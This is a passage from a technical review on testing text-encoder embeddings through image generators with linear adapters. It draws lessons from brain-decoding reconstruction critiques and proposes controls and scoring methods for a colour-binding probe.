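Some failures come from the generator's training. *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) searched the captions of LAION-2B, a large collection of web images, for words such as "left" and "below". Only 0.72% of captions contained one, and 64.1% of the relations were left or right. Generators can't learn even left and right from these captions, because training mirrors images at random, so "a dog to the left of a cat" accompanies both arrangements equally often. If a generator trained this way puts the dog on the wrong side, the picture doesn't show whether the encoder held the correct position.

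Many other gaps are harder to predict. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) searched automatically for the smallest combinations of concepts that make a generator fail. It found more than 247,000 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and linked them to scarce training data.

Other content can't appear in any picture. "The dog chased the cat" and "the dog will chase the cat" fit the same pictures, and so do "close the door" and "could you please close the door?". Even a perfect generator couldn't reveal whether an embedding records tense or politeness. An abstract claim such as "most promises depend on trust" has no particular picture, though the generator will still produce one, perhaps of two people shaking hands. A classifier or a caption decoder works better for such content.

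### Drawing what the prompt only mentions

A correct picture sometimes has to leave out something the text names. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how often generators draw such things anyway, a failure called over-realization. For instance, given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner.

The study used 698 prompts of four kinds. In 200, the object is absent ("with no book in sight"). In 75, someone imagines, believes or remembers it, and in 237 it is part of a figure of speech. In the other 186 it is out of view, like a toy frog in a closed drawer. Claude Opus 5 labelled the images. On whether an image over-realized the object, it agreed with human labels nearly as well as two people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.70 against 0.75).

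The table gives the percentage of images with over-realization:

| Generator | Absent | Imagined | Figurative | Out of view | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 |
| Ideogram v3 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 |
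| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 |

These figures include harmless details such as the tiger on the banner. If we count only images where the object spoils the scene, the figurative rates fall to between 7% and 28%, but the out-of-view rates are still at least 54%. The generator's prior explains little of this, since the object appeared in at most 9% of images when Huang and colleagues replaced its name with a blank.

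The prompts were deliberately difficult. Huang and colleagues kept only those on which Gemini had failed at least once, except for the absent-object prompts, which came from templates. They therefore also tested 397 prompts written by ordinary users. The rates across all eight generators were 60% for absent objects, 51% for imagined ones, 28% for figurative ones and 80% for those out of view. A human check of a sample suggested that these rates were somewhat too high and that 68% was a better estimate for out-of-view objects.

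To see whether the text encoders had recorded the difference, Huang and colleagues paired each prompt with one that does ask for the object, such as "The coach is standing next to a tiger". They then trained a linear probe to tell the two prompts apart using only the vector at the object word (here, "tiger") from the layer the generator uses. They tested the probe on object words outside the training set, where chance accuracy is 50%.

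| Text encoder | Absent | Imagined | Figurative | Out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 95% | 81% | 87% | 53% |
| CLIP-bigG/14 | 96% | 87% | 87% | 60% |
| T5-XXL | 95% | 89% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 92% | 91% | 60% |

For the first three kinds, the generator received clearly different vectors depending on whether the prompt asked for the object, yet it often drew the object either way. The failure therefore occurs largely after the encoder. Prompts that the probe separated more clearly didn't consistently produce fewer failures.

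Attention in three of the image networks supports this. The object's name received 83% to 90% as much attention as in the counterpart prompt, while cue words such as "no" and "like" received less than ordinary words. Adding an explicit sentence that no tiger should appear didn't help the open generators either. The share of pictures showing the object went from 86% to 85% for imagined objects and rose from 54% to 66% for figurative ones. In GPT-Image-1.5, the same sentence lowered the share from 89% to 14% for imagined objects and from 57% to 8% for figurative ones.

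The probe could succeed by detecting a trace of "no" or "as fierce as" in the vector, even if the encoder hasn't determined that the tiger should be left out of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which supplies Qwen-Image's text vectors, can also answer questions, so Huang and colleagues asked it whether the object would be visible. It correctly answered no for 100% of the absent objects, 75% of the imagined ones and 84% of the figurative ones. Changing the encoder can still help a generator use such information, as TNG-CLIP's better negation scores suggest.

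For objects out of view, the probe stayed near chance at every layer of every encoder. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoders lose this information, but the evidence is weaker than for the other three kinds. In "A desk drawer is completely closed. Inside is a green frog toy", the probe uses only the vector at "frog", while the generator also receives the one at "closed". Sometimes the cue comes after the object, and left-to-right encoders like CLIP and Qwen can't include it in the object's vector. T5 can, but it still reached only 62%.

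Qwen2.5-VL's answers also suggest that some of the information was available. The model answered that the object wouldn't be visible for 56% of the out-of-view prompts, but only 15% of their counterparts. The safest conclusion is that the encoders don't link the closed drawer to the frog in the frog's own vector. The encoder is a plausible cause of the wrong picture here, but an unlikely one for the tiger.

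### Earlier probes of spatial position

In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already used classifiers to look for the cause of wrong spatial relations. For a caption such as "a book is on top of a cup", the classifier had to label the vector at "book" as top and the one at "cup" as bottom. They trained it on 170 nouns and tested it on 30 others.

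| Text encoder | Linear classifier | Three-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| T5-small | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| VLC-L/16, a vision-language model | 96.1% | 99.8% |

Even a perfect left-to-right encoder would score 75%. The vector at "book" is the same whether the caption continues "is on top of a cup" or "is at the bottom of a cup", so the classifier has to guess there and is right half the time. If it is always right at "cup", its overall accuracy is 75%. Chang and colleagues blame an inherent weakness of CLIP's text encoder, but the result doesn't show that CLIP loses the relation, only that the first noun's vector can't contain it. This can still be a handicap, and the generators that Chang and colleagues trained with CLIP learned more slowly than those they trained with T5-small.

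A good encoder wasn't enough either. With T5-small as the encoder, generators scored below 50% on new pairs of objects when the training set was small and some objects never appeared in one of the two positions. Many open-source image networks also lacked explicit information about where each part of the image is, and adding it improved the results.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *CoMPaSS*, blame T5 as well as CLIP. They compared the embeddings of prompts of the form "A to the left of B" with those of three variants: the equivalent "B to the right of A" and two with the opposite meaning. The equivalent variant had the most similar embedding in only 4.84% of 6,320 cases for T5-XXL, and in 0.02% for CLIP ViT-L. Random choice would give 33%.

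Such low scores suggest that wording dominates the similarity, since "A to the right of B" differs from the original by one word. The encoding may still contain the relation, since Chang and colleagues' linear classifiers read positions from T5 accurately. *ORCA* (2026) likewise argues that text encoders preserve a scene's structure in a form that generators aren't trained to use.

### Locating a failure

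Testing one stage at a time can separate lost information from information that is hard to reach. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten image encoders this way on left and right. On real photographs, a linear classifier could read left and right from part of the pooled vector with 77% to 99% accuracy, but matching images to captions stayed at chance. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked for only one encoder. On artificial scenes, the pooled vectors of nearly all the encoders had lost which object was on which side, although the features of individual image patches still contained it.

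When a picture leaves out a property, a researcher can run three tests in order: train a classifier for that property on the target embedding, train the same kind of classifier on the adapter's output, and generate a picture of the same text with the native encoder.

| Embedding | Adapter output | Native encoder's picture | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not readable | – | – | The encoder, or non-linear storage |
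| Readable | Not readable | – | The adapter |
| Readable | Readable | Right | The form of the adapter's output |
| Readable | Readable | Wrong | The generator, or a form it can't use |

If the linear classifier fails on the embedding, a non-linear one with a control task can show whether the content is there in another form. The comparison between the first two tests is clean because the adapter is linear. A classifier with weights v and offset k computes, from the adapter's output,

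v · (Wh + b) + k = (Wᵀv) · h + (v · b + k)

A linear classifier on Wh is also a linear classifier on h. The adapter therefore can't make a property newly readable to such a classifier, and a clear drop in accuracy from h to Wh means that W has removed or nearly removed the property. But a classifier can detect a difference too small to affect the picture, so it helps to check that the two texts' mapped vectors are about as far apart as those for a change the generator draws reliably, such as red to blue.

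Suppose a linear adapter, fitted by regression, connects Flan-T5-XXL to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the image for "a book is on top of a cup" shows the cup on the book. Chang and colleagues' linear classifier recovers the positions from this encoder with 99.3% accuracy, so the encoder is not the problem. In this example, accuracy drops to 60% on the adapter's output, which is plausible for an adapter trained to match CLIP's vectors.

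The researcher then trains the adapter through the generator instead. Accuracy rises to 97%, but the pictures still show the cup on the book. Stable Diffusion also gets 45 of 50 pictures wrong with CLIP's own vectors, which could be due to CLIP or to the image network. To find out which, the researcher fits prompt vectors directly to photographs of books lying on cups, as Zarei and colleagues did for colours. If the new pictures are right, the generator can draw the scene and the adapter hasn't found a suitable form for it. If they are still wrong, the generator probably can't draw it. Neither result would be evidence that T5 fails to encode the scene.

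## What did brain decoding learn from the same design?

Neuroscientists have tested the same design with brain scans in place of text embeddings. They scan a person's brain while the person looks at thousands of photographs, fit a linear regression from the brain activity to the prompt vectors of the photographs' captions, and pass the predicted vectors to a frozen image generator. The generated images looked impressive enough that other researchers began to check where the detail came from.

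The adapter is the same ridge regression described earlier, with the native encoder's vectors as targets, but its inputs are functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Two scans of a person looking at the same photograph always differ somewhat, whereas a text encoder gives a sentence the same vectors every time. Scanner time also limits the training data to thousands of photographs. However, brain researchers can compare the generated picture with the photograph the person saw, while a text has no single correct picture.

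### From scans to prompt vectors

The systems below use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains brain scans of eight people viewing photographs from MS-COCO in up to 30,000 trials each. *MindDiffuser* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear regression from these scans to the 77 × 768 table that Stable Diffusion accepts as its prompt. It used only the first 15 of the 77 vectors because MS-COCO captions rarely exceed 15 tokens. This reduced the number of outputs from 59,136 to 11,520.

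Besides the prompt vectors, MindDiffuser uses another regression to predict the compressed image from which denoising starts. It then adjusts both predictions until the picture matches image features that it also reads from the scan. When only the prompt was wrong, two elephants could come out as two horses or two children in the correct position. Lu and colleagues compared MindDiffuser with earlier systems on test images selected for a decoding accuracy of at least 0.3. This excludes the images on which the regression did badly, so the comparison doesn't show how often the method works.

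*Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) presents Brain-Diffuser, which uses ridge regression to predict all 77 text vectors, 257 vectors from CLIP's image encoder, and a rough starting picture. Every pretrained network stays frozen. For the first participant, whose data has 15,724 voxels, the text regression alone fits about 930 million weights using only 8,859 photographs.

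Ozcelik and VanRullen removed one component at a time. The last two columns of the table show how often the generated picture was closer to the correct photograph than to another test photograph, as measured by two image-recognition networks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version, for one participant | Pixel correlation | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting picture only | 0.358 | 77.0% | 71.1% |
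| Without the starting picture | 0.143 | 87.3% | 92.6% |
| Without the text vectors | 0.279 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Without the image vectors | 0.327 | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| Full system | 0.305 | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Removing the text vectors hardly changes the scores, so the full system's pictures don't prove that the regression recovers captions from the brain. The other two inputs could supply nearly all the information in the pictures. A text-encoder probe with a single input avoids this ambiguity, but not if the researcher also supplies a starting image or adds native vectors to the prompt.

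In *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) report that their original pipeline, which fed CLIP vectors predicted from brain activity into Stable Diffusion, produced blurry pictures with the right general content. They suggest that the generator's text conditioning is vulnerable to noise in the predicted vectors.

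Their solution was to predict the features that an image-captioning model uses, have that model write a sentence, and give the sentence to Stable Diffusion as an ordinary prompt. Averaged over four participants, identification accuracy with the Inception network rose from 74.3% to 85.8%. This fits their explanation, since the generator now received vectors produced from real text. However, the new method also used different brain-predicted features and a captioning model that had already learned what photographs tend to show, so removing the noise may account for only part of the gain.

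### Testing the pictures on unfamiliar photographs

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's original pipeline, which they call StableDiffusionReconstruction. They compared both with iCNN, an older method that uses no text. iCNN predicts the features of an image-recognition network from the scan, then searches for an image with those features.

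On NSD, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the test photographs, as its developers had reported. Shirakawa and colleagues then retrained the methods on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset with 1,200 training photographs. Its test set has 50 photographs from categories absent from the training set and 40 artificial images, such as simple shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so they paid online workers to write five for each training photograph.

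The text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures that often had little to do with what the person had seen. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets, so the scans contained visual information that the text-guided pictures didn't show.

One reason for the difference was the choice of test images. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP text vectors of NSD's captions in two dimensions and identified about 40 clusters by eye. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe most of them. Training and test photographs fell into the same clusters and often had similar layouts.

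To test whether the regression could predict vectors for clusters it hadn't been trained on, they removed one cluster at a time from the training data. For example, they removed all photographs of skiing and checked whether the vectors predicted for a skiing photograph were closer to the average skiing vector than to any of the other 39 averages. Accuracy was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, because the predictions moved towards clusters that remained in the training set. A control trained on the same number of photographs, drawn from all the clusters, was much more accurate.

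Predictions were imprecise even for familiar topics. In another test, the predicted CLIP vectors had to be closer to the true vectors of the test photograph than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs, and they almost never were. The features that iCNN predicts did moderately well on the same test.

Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators a photograph's true features, which a perfect regression would have predicted from brain activity. The text-guided methods returned pictures with a similar meaning but a different appearance. In Brain-Diffuser, the features used to make the starting picture reproduced the photograph well, and the CLIP features caused most of the deviation. Better brain data therefore couldn't have made these systems reproduce what a person saw.

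The original publication of StableDiffusionReconstruction generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. In their most striking test, Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with randomised brain data. They shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, independently of the other voxels, which destroyed the link between scan and photograph. The selected pictures still included convincing examples.

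A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If each picture showed one of 40 equally common topics at random, the best of five would have the right topic with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. At that rate, about 117 of NSD's 982 shared test photographs would get at least one picture with the right topic. Five pictures from one scan aren't really independent, but a handful of successes is enough for a figure in a paper.

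Takagi and Nishimoto had already changed this practice before the critique appeared. Their 2023 report shows three pictures chosen at random from five and averages its scores over all five. They also checked whether memorisation by the generator had inflated their scores, because about 7% of the test photographs were in the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Excluding those photographs left the Inception score at 74.3%, which makes direct memorisation an unlikely explanation. The check doesn't address the similarity between NSD's own training and test photographs.

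### Why the predictions stay near the training examples

The failure on new categories follows partly from the formula for ridge regression. In the earlier notation, the columns of H and G are the training inputs and native vectors after subtracting their averages, h̄ and ḡ. For a new input h, the adapter outputs

c = ḡ + W(h − h̄), with W = GHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

If m stands for the vector Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹(h − h̄), this becomes

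c = ḡ + Gm = ḡ + m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + mₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the i-th column of G. Whatever the input, the output is the average training prompt plus a weighted sum of the training prompts' deviations from it. A direction in prompt space along which the training prompts never vary can't vary in the output either. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

Suppose prompt vectors had only three numbers, and all the training captions described either dogs, with the vector (1, 0, 0), or horses, with (0, 1, 0). The third number, which might stand for stripes, is then always zero in the adapter's output. If a zebra's native vector is (0.2, 0.8, 0.6), the closest vector the adapter can output is (0.2, 0.8, 0), and the generator draws something close to a plain horse, even if the input records the stripes perfectly.

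Having too few training examples is enough to cause this problem. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) splits the squared error of a prediction into two parts. The first is the distance from the true vector to the closest point the regression could reach, and the second is the distance from that point to the actual prediction. With 1,200 training photographs and roughly a million features to predict, the first part made up about 70% of the error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. Computing that part requires only the training and test targets, so a researcher can measure how much a training set restricts the pictures before collecting any brain data.

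Otsuka and colleagues also tried sparse regression, which chooses a separate set of voxels for each output and so doesn't confine the predictions in this way. It reduced the error only modestly for the features of an image-recognition network and not at all for CLIP features. They attribute much of the remaining error to noise in the scans.

More examples of the same kind don't help either. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues with 500,000 training examples, ridge regression never identified a new cluster when the training data came from only a few. With enough different clusters, it identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. This is encouraging, because covering every combination of features would have required exponentially many. They also warn that nonlinear adapters may be more prone to collapse, because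 they can fit the training examples more closely.

### How a category becomes a detailed picture

A regression trained on 40 clusters can behave much like a classifier with 40 labels. Suppose a person looks at a photograph of a giraffe beside some trees, and the scan contains only enough information to move the predicted vectors near the average for giraffe captions. The generator prior then supplies what is typical of giraffe photographs: the pattern on the coat, the grass, the sky and probably a few trees. The test photograph is also a typical giraffe photograph, so the generated picture matches it in many details that did not come from the scan.

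Choosing among 40 equally likely labels conveys log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Everything else in the picture comes from the generator and the noise. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the text-guided reconstructions are largely a mixture of this kind of classification and invented detail. They add that realism was reasonable evidence of accuracy when it was hard to produce any realistic image from a brain scan, but a diffusion model can now produce one from almost any input.

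The usual scores can hide the problem. A common test asks whether a prediction is closer to the right photograph than to another one from the test set. Suppose the test set has k equally large categories and the system always recognises the category but nothing within it. It then succeeds whenever the other photograph comes from a different category, and half the time otherwise:

accuracy = (1 − 1/k) + (1/k) · ½ = 1 − 1/(2k)

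This gives 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and 98.75% with 40. In the experiment with removed clusters, scores on this test often stayed above 50% even when the regression never identified the right cluster.

### Recommended checks and a response

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, where no photograph of the true content exists. They describe collapse as a chain in which clustered training data pull the predictions towards a few typical vectors, the generator turns these vectors into convincing typical images, and the images score well on tests built from the same categories.

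Their main recommendation is to measure how much a score depends on the particular scan. The researcher runs the finished system again with a scan from another trial, keeping the generator and seeds the same, and calculates

Λ = score with the right scan − score with another scan

Λ depends on which other scan is used for comparison. Suppose the system scores 80% on the giraffe photograph with the right scan, 50% with a scan from someone looking at an aeroplane, and 80% with a scan from someone looking at a different giraffe. Λ is then 30 points with the aeroplane scan but zero with the other giraffe scan, so the system can detect a giraffe but nothing specific to this one. Zhang and colleagues present Λ as a proposal not yet validated on independent data.

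Their checklist of ten items also asks researchers to test on categories absent from training, report the overlap between training and test data, feed true features into the generator, and decide in advance how to choose pictures. They scored ten studies against it in a single pass. None reported the overlap analysis or the test with true features, and only one fully reported a comparison with mismatched data.

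The review describes one response from developers of a text-guided method. MIRAGE predicts text and image vectors by ridge regression and passes them to a frozen generator. In its evaluation, people chose which of two pictures looked more like the target, and the wrong option was a picture the same system had made from a randomly chosen brain pattern. Both options therefore benefited equally from the generator's realism. Zhang and colleagues collected results of this kind from two publications, with 50% as chance:

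| System | Seen shapes | Seen scenes | Imagined shapes | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.77% | 87.66% | 73.93% | 83.19% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.79% | 88.46% | 68.20% | 82.70% |
| MindEye2 | 75.54% | 90.56% | 50.21% | 64.83% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 48.95% | 50.20% | 57.26% | 48.31% |

StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than chance overall, which supports the critique. Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depended on the scans, but that result could still come from classification. A random brain pattern usually belongs to a different image, so getting the category right is enough to do better than the random pattern. The simple shapes are harder to explain this way, since they don't belong to NSD's photographic categories. For Brain-Diffuser, though, the predicted starting picture may have supplied the shape without the text vectors.

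The table also suggests that a simpler map, such as a linear adapter, may cope better with inputs unlike its training data. All these systems learned from scans of people looking at pictures, so scans of people imagining pictures are an unfamiliar kind of input. MindEye2, whose decoder is more complex, had the best score on seen scenes but fell to chance on imagined shapes. The scores of MIRAGE and Brain-Diffuser, which both use ridge regression, fell much less. StableDiffusionReconstruction is also linear, but it was already at chance on seen images, so its score had little room to fall. This evidence is only suggestive, because the systems differ in other ways too.

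### What changes when the input is a text embedding

Blurring should be less of a problem for a text-encoder probe because it has no measurement noise to average out, so a small ridge penalty may be enough. Some prediction error will remain, because the native vectors contain information that a linear map can't recover from the target encoder, and the generator may be just as sensitive to that error. A blurred picture is therefore a reason to check the adapter before attributing the blur to the encoder.

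The shortage of examples also matters less. A matrix shared by all tokens has only 768 outputs, and a few thousand varied captions can easily cover that many directions. The pooled map starts from an embedding of 1,024 numbers, so its outputs can vary along at most 1,024 of the 59,136 directions in prompt space. More captions can improve the choice of those directions but can't increase their number.

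For a text encoder, the test with true features should check whether the generator's image fits the text when the generator receives the native encoder's vectors. A brain decoder fails if it draws a different giraffe from the one the person saw, but any giraffe beside any trees fits the text "a giraffe beside some trees".

The warnings about selecting the best picture, scoring against easy alternatives and trusting realism apply fully to the text case, since none of them depends on noise. The warning about variety applies too. NSD's photographs and captions come from MS-COCO, which Cai and colleagues also used to train the projector for TNG-CLIP. If a researcher trains a linear adapter on MS-COCO captions and tests it on other MS-COCO captions, a picture of a giraffe beside some trees may show only that the encoder's vector for the caption lies near those of other giraffe captions. Testing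 a new combination, such as "a giraffe asleep in a bathtub", would reveal more.

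## Which controls would make the probe trustworthy?

A researcher can build the checks used in brain decoding into a picture probe from the start. Suppose the probe is meant to test whether a sentence encoder represents which object has which colour. The encoder outputs a pooled embedding of 768 numbers.

### Captions, seeds and training

The captions can follow a dataset from *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, which combines 12 animals with 8 colours. Each scene has two different animals in two different colours, so there are 12 × 11 × 8 × 7 / 2 = 3,696 descriptions. The probe can replace the animals with 12 objects that have no usual colour, because the generator would draw a banana yellow by default. Swapping the two colours in any description gives another description in the set, which makes 1,848 minimal pairs.

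The researcher sets aside 200 pairs for testing and 100 for choosing settings, and trains on the other 1,548. Twins have to stay in the same set. If "a blue cube and a red sphere" were in the training set and its twin in the test set, an adapter that had memorised the first would tend to get the second wrong.

"Red cube" still appears in training in other combinations, so the test covers new scenes but not new coloured objects. A stricter version would leave "red cube" out of training entirely. However, failing that test wouldn't show that the encoder had lost the colours, because the encoder might use a separate direction for each coloured object, and an adapter can't learn to use a direction that never varied in training.

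Each description appears in both orders, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue sphere and a red cube". This prevents a shortcut that the same study found in an older dataset, where the animal on the left was always blue or grass-textured and the animal on the right was always red or stone-textured. A classifier could get the colour right in that dataset by working out which side the animal was on.

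Two objects per caption are enough. *VSC* (Do, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested a system designed to help Stable Diffusion 3.5 put attributes, such as colours and textures, on the right objects. The system's score fell from 0.81 with three objects to 0.25 with five. The paper also reports that, on a standard set of colour prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.37 in version 1.4, 0.50 in version 2.1 and 0.76 in version 3.5.

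Version 3.5 therefore leaves the most room for a good encoder to do well. But its image network is a transformer, which may be able to infer the colours from word order. The U-Net in version 2.1 seems to depend more on the text encoder, so the researcher uses 2.1 as the main generator and 3.5 as the second.

The adapter learns by ridge regression to predict the native prompts of the 6,192 training captions (1,548 pairs, two captions each, in two orders). All captions follow one sentence pattern and use only words that the generator's tokeniser keeps whole, so each kind of word always falls in the same row of the prompt table. This avoids the layout problem of pooled embeddings.

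The researcher chooses the ridge penalty and the guidance weight using the 100 spare pairs, then records both settings and one seed for each test pair before generating any test pictures. Both captions of a pair use the same seed in every condition. The researcher keeps the first picture generated, even if it looks bad, because picking the best of several would add information that didn't come from the embedding.

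A pair counts as correct only if both pictures are correct. This resembles Winoground's group score, which *DEPICT* (2026) describes as requiring a scorer to match two images and two captions correctly in both directions.

### What each control rules out

| Condition | What replaces the target encoder's vectors | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Native encoder | The generator's own prompts, without an adapter | The generator can't draw these scenes |
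| Untrained encoder | Vectors from the same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the adapter are enough |
| Shuffled captions | The target's vectors, with an adapter trained on mismatched prompts | Any adapter trained on these prompts gives such pictures |
| Unordered words | A combination of word averages | The words alone are enough |
| Ordered words | The same, with separate averages for each place in the sentence | Word order is enough, and the generator does the rest |
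| Constant | The average training prompt, for every caption | The generator prior is enough |
| Second generator | The target's vectors, with a new adapter | The result is peculiar to one generator |

Each control that changes the encoder needs its own adapter, trained on the same captions with the same procedure for choosing the penalty.

For the unordered words, let m be the target encoder's average vector over all training captions, and m_red its average over those containing "red". The control vector for "a red cube and a blue sphere" is

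u = m_red + m_cube + m_blue + m_sphere − 3m

Swapping the colours doesn't change u, so the generator draws the same picture for both captions and can't get a pair right. If the scorer accepts any pairs in this condition, something is wrong with the scoring.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* uses a less exact bag-of-words control, a CLIP text encoder retrained from random weights to name the colours in a caption without linking them to objects. Linear classifiers succeeded on its vectors, which suggests that traces of the colour-object pairing remained.

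The unordered average is too weak to be the only baseline, because Spingarn and colleagues found that FLUX.1 put colours on the right objects just as well from position-tagged words as from full vectors. In the ordered control, m_red is the average over captions in which "red" is the first colour, and likewise for the other three words. This control contains the words and their positions but nothing the encoder computed by combining the words.

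The untrained encoder may also get some pairs right, because a random network still gives different sentences different vectors. It should use the target encoder's tokeniser and produce vectors with the same dimension and a similar norm. Wang and colleagues matched the dimension and norm of their random token vectors to T5's.

A further check is to test the probe on captions with one object, such as "a red cube". If it can't draw one red cube, its mistakes with two objects are little evidence about the encoder. *Auto-Comp* (2026), a benchmark for models like CLIP, includes such a test to confirm that failures with several objects come from errors in linking colours to objects and not from errors in basic recognition.

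To compare two sentence encoders, the researcher has to match the adapter's size and the number of vectors per text, as well as the captions. An encoder with 4,096 numbers per vector gives the adapter over five times as many weights as one with 768. Multiplying the longer vectors by a fixed random matrix with 768 rows removes this advantage and roughly preserves the distances between captions. Keeping only the largest principal components would be riskier, because the difference between twins may be small enough to be lost. The researcher also shouldn't compare one encoder's pooled embedding with eight token vectors from another. Researchers can rarely match the encoders' training data, so they usually can't attribute a difference between two existing encoders to design alone.

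### Scoring the pictures

CLIP similarity between picture and caption is a poor way to score the results here. Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes its prompts from a CLIP text encoder, and the adapter learned to imitate that encoder. If CLIP confuses the two captions, the generator may draw the wrong colours and the similarity score may not reveal the error. The problem is worse when CLIP is also the target encoder.

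CLIP similarity is also insensitive. In *PiCo* (2025), six ways of generating pictures from 400 prompts had CLIP scores between 16.22 and 16.35. These scores were too close to separate the six methods, and the researchers relied mainly on human judgments.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared twelve automatic scorers with human ratings of 2,400 pictures. The table gives the rank correlation with people on prompts about colour, where 1 is perfect agreement:

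| Scorer | Method | Correlation on colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity of image and text vectors | 0.282 |
| ImageReward | Model trained on human preferences | 0.580 |
| B-VQA | Questions about each object and its attribute | 0.610 |
| VQAScore | Question about the whole prompt | 0.678 |
| TIFA | Questions covering the parts of the prompt | 0.684 |
| DA Score | Questions about each object and its attribute | 0.772 |

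The pictures came from older systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the figures suit the main generator better than the second.

Another method is to use an object detector, as the benchmark GenEval does, with CLIP naming each object's colour. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's scores with 23,226 human annotations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 44.8 on GenEval and 42.5 with people, but the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored only 69.6 on GenEval and 77.0 with people. A probe that used GenEval to compare these two generators could therefore understate the advantage of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by about ten points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gap between GenEval and people was 17.7 points. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct.

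Models that answer questions about images do better. On their own benchmark, Kamath and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a correct picture above an incorrect one. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation gave an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Separate questions also stayed closer to human judgment on pictures from newer generators. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority of five people on 87% of items.

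The wording of the question matters because a model may answer yes too readily. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) measures how often a model says yes when asked about an attribute the object lacks. To avoid suggesting the answer, *SANEval* (2026) finds each object, crops the picture around it and asks an open question such as "what color is the bird?"

The open question suits this probe, and its answers support more than a pass-or-fail score. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) separately counts cases where a model gives an object the other object's colour, such as a blue cube beside a red sphere when the text describes a red cube and a blue sphere. Many such mistakes point to a lost link between colour and object. Missing spheres or muddy colours point to a weak adapter or generator.

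The researcher should also have people judge a random sample of pictures from every condition. Three raters, who don't know which condition produced the picture, see it with both captions in random order. They choose the caption that fits better, then say whether it fits completely. The forced choice prevents lenient raters from accepting both captions, and the second answer identifies pictures that fit neither.

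Kamath and colleagues asked about image quality in a separate question, so that an ugly but correct picture wouldn't lose points for accuracy. All three raters agreed on 85.1% of the pictures. People also misjudge some swapped colours, with accuracy between 94% and 97.5% on the colour tests in *Auto-Comp*.

How often a scorer agrees with people depends on the question. When Spingarn and colleagues asked whether one of two pictures matched its prompt significantly better, Gemma-3 agreed with users on 62% of GenEval prompts, and users agreed with each other on 73%. That question is much more open to interpretation than naming the colour of a cube.

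Agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 1,600 text summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves. People probably disagree less about colours than about the quality of a summary, but a report on the probe should still describe the raters.

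This probe counts individual pairs, so it isn't enough for a scorer to agree with people on averages. The best alignment scorer in *WeGenBench* (2026) ranked whole generators much as people did (correlation 0.91), but its AUC for choosing between two pictures was only 0.75.

The human sample can also correct the automatic score. If the scorer accepts a share s of the pairs that people call right and a share f of those they call wrong, and the true share of right pairs is p, the expected score is

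q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

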